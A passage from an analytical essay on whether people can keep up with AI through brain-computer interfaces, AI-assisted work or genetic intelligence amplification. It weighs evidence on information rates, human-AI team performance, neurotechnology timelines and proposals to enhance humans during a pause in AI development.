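Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants a merger for a different reason. His 2017 blog post *The Merge* compared humans and AI to two species that both want to be dominant, and concluded that joining them was probably the best outcome available. Otherwise humans might turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for AI, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Most guesses he heard put the merger between 2025 and 2075. But he also wrote that it had already begun, through phones and social media, and that it might consist of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot, a definition so broad that the forecast can hardly fail.

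Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which announced $252 million of funding in January 2026. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* describes its first line of research, which uses ultrasound to detect brain cell activity and adds proteins to the cells to make the signal clearer. Merge's founders surveyed the existing methods and decided that none would meet their goals. Delivering the proteins would probably require gene therapy, and no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. The company intends to "think in decades rather than years", according to TechInformed.

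Ray Kurzweil has postponed his forecast for connecting brains to machines but not his forecast for human-level AI. In 1999 he expected most people to have neural implants in the 2020s. In an interview in Fortune (2013), he expected the average person's brain to be connected in the 2030s, through computers the size of blood cells. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives the same decade. He still expects human-level AI in 2029 and a full merger of humans and machines in about 2045, dates that Fortune (2026) repeated in July. On his current dates, machines would reach human level before most people are connected to them.

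In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company that hopes to send magnetically controlled nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports seeing a non-working mock-up of the company's headset.

| Project | Method | Date for healthy users | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Electrode threads in the brain | Musk said in 2017: 8 to 10 years | A little over 30 patients |
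| Merge Labs | Ultrasound and proteins | None given | Laboratory research |
| Subsense | Inhaled nanoparticles | None given | Experiments on mice |

The neurologist Philip Kennedy went further than any of them in his 2014 paper. He wanted people to have total memory, unlimited calculation and instant communication, so that machines would never overtake them. But he saw a serious difficulty, because nobody knew how a brain could absorb so much information. He suggested leaving the knowledge in outside computers and looking it up, perhaps the way people use a search engine. People can already do that with a phone, so his proposal would help only if the brain link were much faster than a screen.

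### How much could a faster link carry?

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated how much information people's actions carry. They counted only differences between actions that change the result of a task. An expert typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A champion who solves the cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits a second. Most other activities they examined came out near 10 bits a second, although reading was several times faster.

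The same method allows a rough comparison of ways to produce text, counting five letters to a word and one bit to a letter.

| Way of producing text | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary typing | 45 | 3.8 |
| UC Davis speech implant, at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink speech implant | 75 | 6.3 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |

A healthy person dictating to a computer is already twice as fast as someone using the best speech implant. Neuralink's cursor record doesn't belong in the table because it doesn't measure text.

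Musk has also said that people average less than one bit a second over a whole day, according to Muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, and he is about right. Matthias Mehl and colleagues estimated in 2007, from recordings of students, that people speak about 16,000 words a day. At five bits a word, that is 80,000 bits, or 0.9 bits a second over 24 hours. But 16,000 words take only 100 minutes at conversational speed. People could say far more than they do, so for most of the day the speed of speech isn't what limits how much they communicate.

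A faster channel would still leave people far behind computers. If people communicate at 100 bits a second and computers at a trillion, computers are ten billion times faster. A device that made people a thousand times faster would reduce that to ten million. The comparison is uneven, though, because most of what passes between computers is raw data. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person's senses take in around a billion bits of raw data a second.

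Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski disputed the figure of 10 bits a second in a 2025 paper, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. They objected that it leaves out the constant unconscious adjustments that keep a person upright or steady a hand, which would raise the total a great deal. Estimates for speech vary too. In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues found a rate of about 39 bits a second across 17 languages. Their figure is that high partly because they took less context into account when judging how predictable the next syllable was.

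These objections matter for understanding the brain, and the first also matters for controlling a robotic body. They support Musk's argument less, because people don't use their balance to instruct an AI, and speech at 39 bits per second would still be billions of times slower than the machines.

### Why a faster link need not mean faster thought

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) separates three things that people call bandwidth: how many signals the device can record, how many distinct brain states a decoder can recognise in them, and how much the person means to express, which is the only one that counts as communication.

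A decoder that gets better at reading early brain activity can send more bits without conveying more of what the person means. A word can be active in the brain while it is still one of several candidates, and a person can prepare a movement and then cancel it. If the device waits for the person to choose and confirm, the person's speed limits communication again. Good predictions can still save time, as they do on a phone keyboard.

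Suppose someone spends eight minutes deciding what to write in an email and two minutes typing it. Even a perfect brain-computer link would save only the two minutes of typing, making the person at most 1.25 times as fast.

Putting knowledge into a brain is harder still. In Jiang's example, a skilled pianist's brain activity copied into a beginner would have to suit the beginner's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes, all of which differ from the pianist's. According to the summary of his book in *SRG 4*, Nick Bostrom thought that direct transfer of ideas between brains was infeasible because each brain represents concepts in its own way. He also thought it would be hard for an implant to outperform the eyes and ears. Monkeys in the experiments Kennedy cites did learn to use artificial signals sent into their brains, but only with practice, much as they would learn a new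 sense.

Jiang leaves open the possibility that the brain could contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that nobody has measured, because all the measurements come from people using their bodies. A device that found such a stream and let people use it would overturn much of this argument.

Finding it would require recording far more of the brain. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from Aleph, a company working on the problem, estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Aleph instead sends ultrasound through the skull to track blood flow, which rises where cells are active. This covers much more of the brain, but blood flow lags behind cell activity by seconds, so it tracks fast thought poorly. In June 2026, the company published a detailed picture of blood vessels.

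The record counts especially against the assumption that restoring lost abilities leads to augmenting healthy people. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum". Forecasters in the 2000s reasoned the same way, but the devices that followed helped patients without improving anyone's thinking. The slow progress of implanted electrodes is weaker evidence about ultrasound or nanoparticles, which might avoid surgery. Without surgery, healthy people could try the devices in large numbers, and developers would learn much faster. Developers would still need to show that a person does hard mental work better with the device than with a keyboard and a microphone.

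### Can people with AI tools stay ahead of AI alone?

Healthy people already use AI tools, so surgery and approval are not obstacles. The test of this claim, and of Vinge's broad version of intelligence amplification, is whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). Human-AI teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

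The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. In one experiment on telling bird species apart, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

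The reason is that as an AI improves, the person overruling it has to get better at recognising its rare errors just to avoid making the results worse. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right and a person overrules ten of them. If six of those ten were mistakes, the team scores 92. If the AI gets 99 right and the person still overrules ten, the team scores 91 at best, because even if the person catches the one mistake, the other nine objections turn right answers into wrong ones.

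Vaccaro and colleagues found more promising results for creating things, such as writing text, than for making decisions. The average for creative tasks favoured the human-AI team, but there were few studies of them and chance could explain the difference. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most used much weaker AI than people had in 2026.

Chess shows how such a partnership can change over a longer period. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players used computers, as Vinge had suggested five years earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters to win an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines. The amateurs had a better method for deciding which program to trust and what to examine more deeply.

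That advantage faded as the programs improved. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and beat a leading program. In correspondence chess, where players may consult computers for days over each move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Human help therefore remained useful for perhaps ten or twenty years after machines overtook the world champion, though nobody can date the end exactly.

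Medicine may have moved through the same stages more quickly. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those using their normal reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. The researchers wrote its prompts when it worked alone, while the doctors had no training in using it, so training might have closed part of the gap. The written cases also didn't test examining a patient or working out what to ask.

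Workplace studies show more favorable results for people, but they rarely test whether people using AI can keep pace with AI alone. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on product development. One person with AI produced proposals about as good as those of two people without it. The experiment didn't include AI working alone, so it cannot show how much the people added.

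In 2026 people still contributed a good deal to open-ended work. In physics, for example, Chandra and colleagues' AI agents needed people to choose the questions. That leaves room for strong teams of people and AI, but the room is shrinking in at least one related task. The best model in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests chose AI experiments more efficiently than the human experts did.

A commenter on the *SRG 4* reading notes argued in 2014 that a human with AI would always beat AI alone, because the human would cover whatever the AI did badly. Another reader answered that most of the intelligence would then come from the AI. Both could be right while AI has large weaknesses. The chess record suggests that in each field, adding a human stops helping once those weaknesses are gone. But the rules of chess define winning, so the record doesn't show when this will happen in work that has no agreed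 measure of success and may need people to define one.

People may also keep a role for reasons other than skill. Patients may want a doctor to take responsibility, and voters may want a person to decide. That would keep humans in charge of AI without making them more capable than AI, and the arrangement would depend on law and custom.

### Could AI speed up neurotechnology enough?

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expected "powerful AI", which he thought could arrive as early as 2026, to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He pointed out that a small number of inventions, including better ways to measure and control brain cells, had driven much of biology's progress. He thought a larger number of capable researchers, even artificial ones, might produce such inventions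 ten times as often. Mind uploading, the most radical possibility, would probably not arrive within those ten years, in his view.

OpenAI hopes for something similar on a smaller scale. Its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that AI will accelerate Merge Labs' work in bioengineering, neuroscience and device design, and that OpenAI will help build the models.

Machine learning has already sped up speech decoding and brain mapping, but it has done much less to shorten the steps that involve a living patient.

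Those steps limit the total speed-up. If waiting that AI can't shorten takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time, and AI makes everything else *s* times as fast, the whole project runs 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*) times as fast.

| Share of the time AI cannot shorten | Everything else 10 times as fast | Everything else 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
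| 25% | 3.1 times | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

Amodei's forecast amounts to a tenfold speed-up overall, which is possible only if unavoidable waiting makes up less than a tenth of the time development now takes. Waiting made up much more than a tenth for past implants, which took ten years or more to get from first patient to approval. Synchron put its first device into a patient in 2019 and was still preparing its pivotal trial in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026).

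Optogenetics, which makes chosen nerve cells respond to light, is one of the inventions Amodei had in mind. Researchers first used it to control mammalian nerve cells in 2005, and three of its pioneers won a Nobel Prize in October 2026. Inside BCI's *Nobel laureate Karl Deisseroth says light-based brain-computer interfaces will take a little* (2026) reports that US regulators expect to decide on an optogenetic treatment for blindness in the first half of 2027, about 22 years after those first experiments. Deisseroth, one of the three laureates, said light-based brain interfaces would probably take "a little time" to build.

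Amodei anticipated the objection about trials. He thought many of them are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large groups and long periods to detect any benefit. A treatment with a large effect could get through trials much faster, and regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. This is a good argument for cures for serious diseases, but a weaker one for enhancement implants. A healthy person has more to lose from a rare injury than a dying patient does, and the only sure way to find out whether an electrode lasts ten years is to wait. AI might find substitutes for waiting, such as laboratory tests that predict how electrodes age, but someone would first have to check those predictions against real implants.

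People and institutions would also add delays. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the AI researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that capabilities will keep growing quickly, perhaps with AI doing much of the research, but they expect the pace of change in society to depend mainly on how fast people and organisations adapt. Brain implants are a good example, because hospitals have to train surgeons and insurers have to agree to pay. Even in China, where the state tried to remove many of these obstacles, doctors wrote few prescriptions after the first approval.

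Even if AI made neurotechnology research ten times faster, neurotechnology would not necessarily catch up, because AI also speeds up research on AI. Neurotechnology would have to gain more from AI than AI research does, but so far AI research has gained more because it gets faster feedback. If the best models' efficiency at choosing AI experiments kept doubling every three months, it would double four times during the 12 months that Neuralink spends counting harmful events in its speech trial.

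The claim also assumes that machines get ahead first. An AI able to do 50 years of neuroscience in five would already be better at neuroscience than the people it was supposed to help. They would have to trust it to design devices for their own brains before they had caught up. The advances Amodei described could make people healthier and perhaps more intelligent even if they never caught up with the machines.

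The old base rates are a weaker guide here than elsewhere, because they come from periods when human researchers did all the work. Memory drugs failed largely because researchers didn't understand memory, and AI might solve that sort of problem. The length of trials is a more lasting obstacle, because it doesn't depend on how clever the researchers are.

### Catching up during a pause

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build a superhuman AI quickly and kept human enhancement as a fallback. He has since almost reversed that plan. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. They see making people more intelligent as a promising use of the time, because smarter researchers might work out how to build AI safely. Human enhancement would not have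 to keep pace with AI during such a halt.

In the 2025 essay *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt sets out why human intelligence amplification (HIA) might reduce the risk of AI killing everyone. The main argument is that people trying to build a powerful AI can fail many times and learn from each attempt, but people trying to make one safe may get only one chance, since a failure could be fatal. They have to understand the problem in advance, so extra intelligence should help them more than it helps the people building the AI.

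Tsvibt also expects a smarter population to produce cures and wealth without AI, which would weaken the main reasons for building it. Smarter AI researchers might see the danger for themselves, and warnings about AI from a large group of obviously brilliant people would be hard to ignore.

One objection to augmentation is that many of the people it made smarter would build AI. The Uncertain Future assumed in 2009 that enhanced researchers would bring AI sooner. Tsvibt accepts that the objection is serious, but replies that a society that steers its smartest people into dangerous work has a deeper problem, which may itself take more intelligence to solve. That may be true in the long run, but the extra researchers could build AI before anyone solved that problem. The objection is weaker if the pause holds, because building AI would be illegal, and stronger if some AI research continues despite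 it.

Another of tsvibt's arguments adapts a test that Bostrom helped devise. If making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best, then more intelligence probably helps. But someone who thinks clever AI researchers are the main source of danger could reject the first premise. Tsvibt doesn't present the argument as a proof.

tsvibt concedes that smarter researchers might still miss the danger, because very intelligent people can deceive themselves when their work depends on it. Some leading AI researchers already give high odds of catastrophe but continue their work, which suggests that understanding the risk is not always enough to stop them.

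The essay gives no timescale, but genetic methods would need decades. If governments stopped AI development in 2027 and a powerful new method led to its first births in 2037, the children would start research at 25, in 2062. If they then needed ten years to solve the safety problem, the pause would have to last until 2072.

A pause would get harder to enforce every year unless it covered chips as well. If computing performance per dollar kept growing about 1.5-fold a year, a training run that cost $1 billion in 2027 would cost about $700 by 2062. The trend might slow if the pause cut demand for AI chips, but better training methods would push the cost down further.

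The methods now on sale would also be too weak. A couple with ten embryos and a fairly good genetic score could expect selection to add about five IQ points. If 100,000 children each gained that much, the number scoring above 145 would rise from about 135 to about 380, assuming the usual bell curve. By the same curve, around 11 million people alive today are already above that level. A few hundred more would make no noticeable difference to AI safety, so the plan needs something like repeated selection, which nobody has shown to be safe or accurate in humans.

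Hawking's point that a generation takes 18 years to grow up applies fully to this plan, and the small gains so far also count against it. Fast feedback did much to put AI ahead, but that advantage would matter less if a treaty halted AI progress. No government has seriously tried to raise adult intelligence by a large amount, so we can't use past results to estimate well what a well-funded programme could do in 40 years. The AI of 2026 could also help with the genetics if the pause allowed people to keep using it.

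A treatment for adults would shorten the timetable most, because it would remove the 25-year wait for children to grow up. In the example above, the first users of a treatment ready in 2037 could complete the same ten years of work by 2047. None of the drugs, implants or stimulation methods tested by December 2026 came close to what the plan requires.
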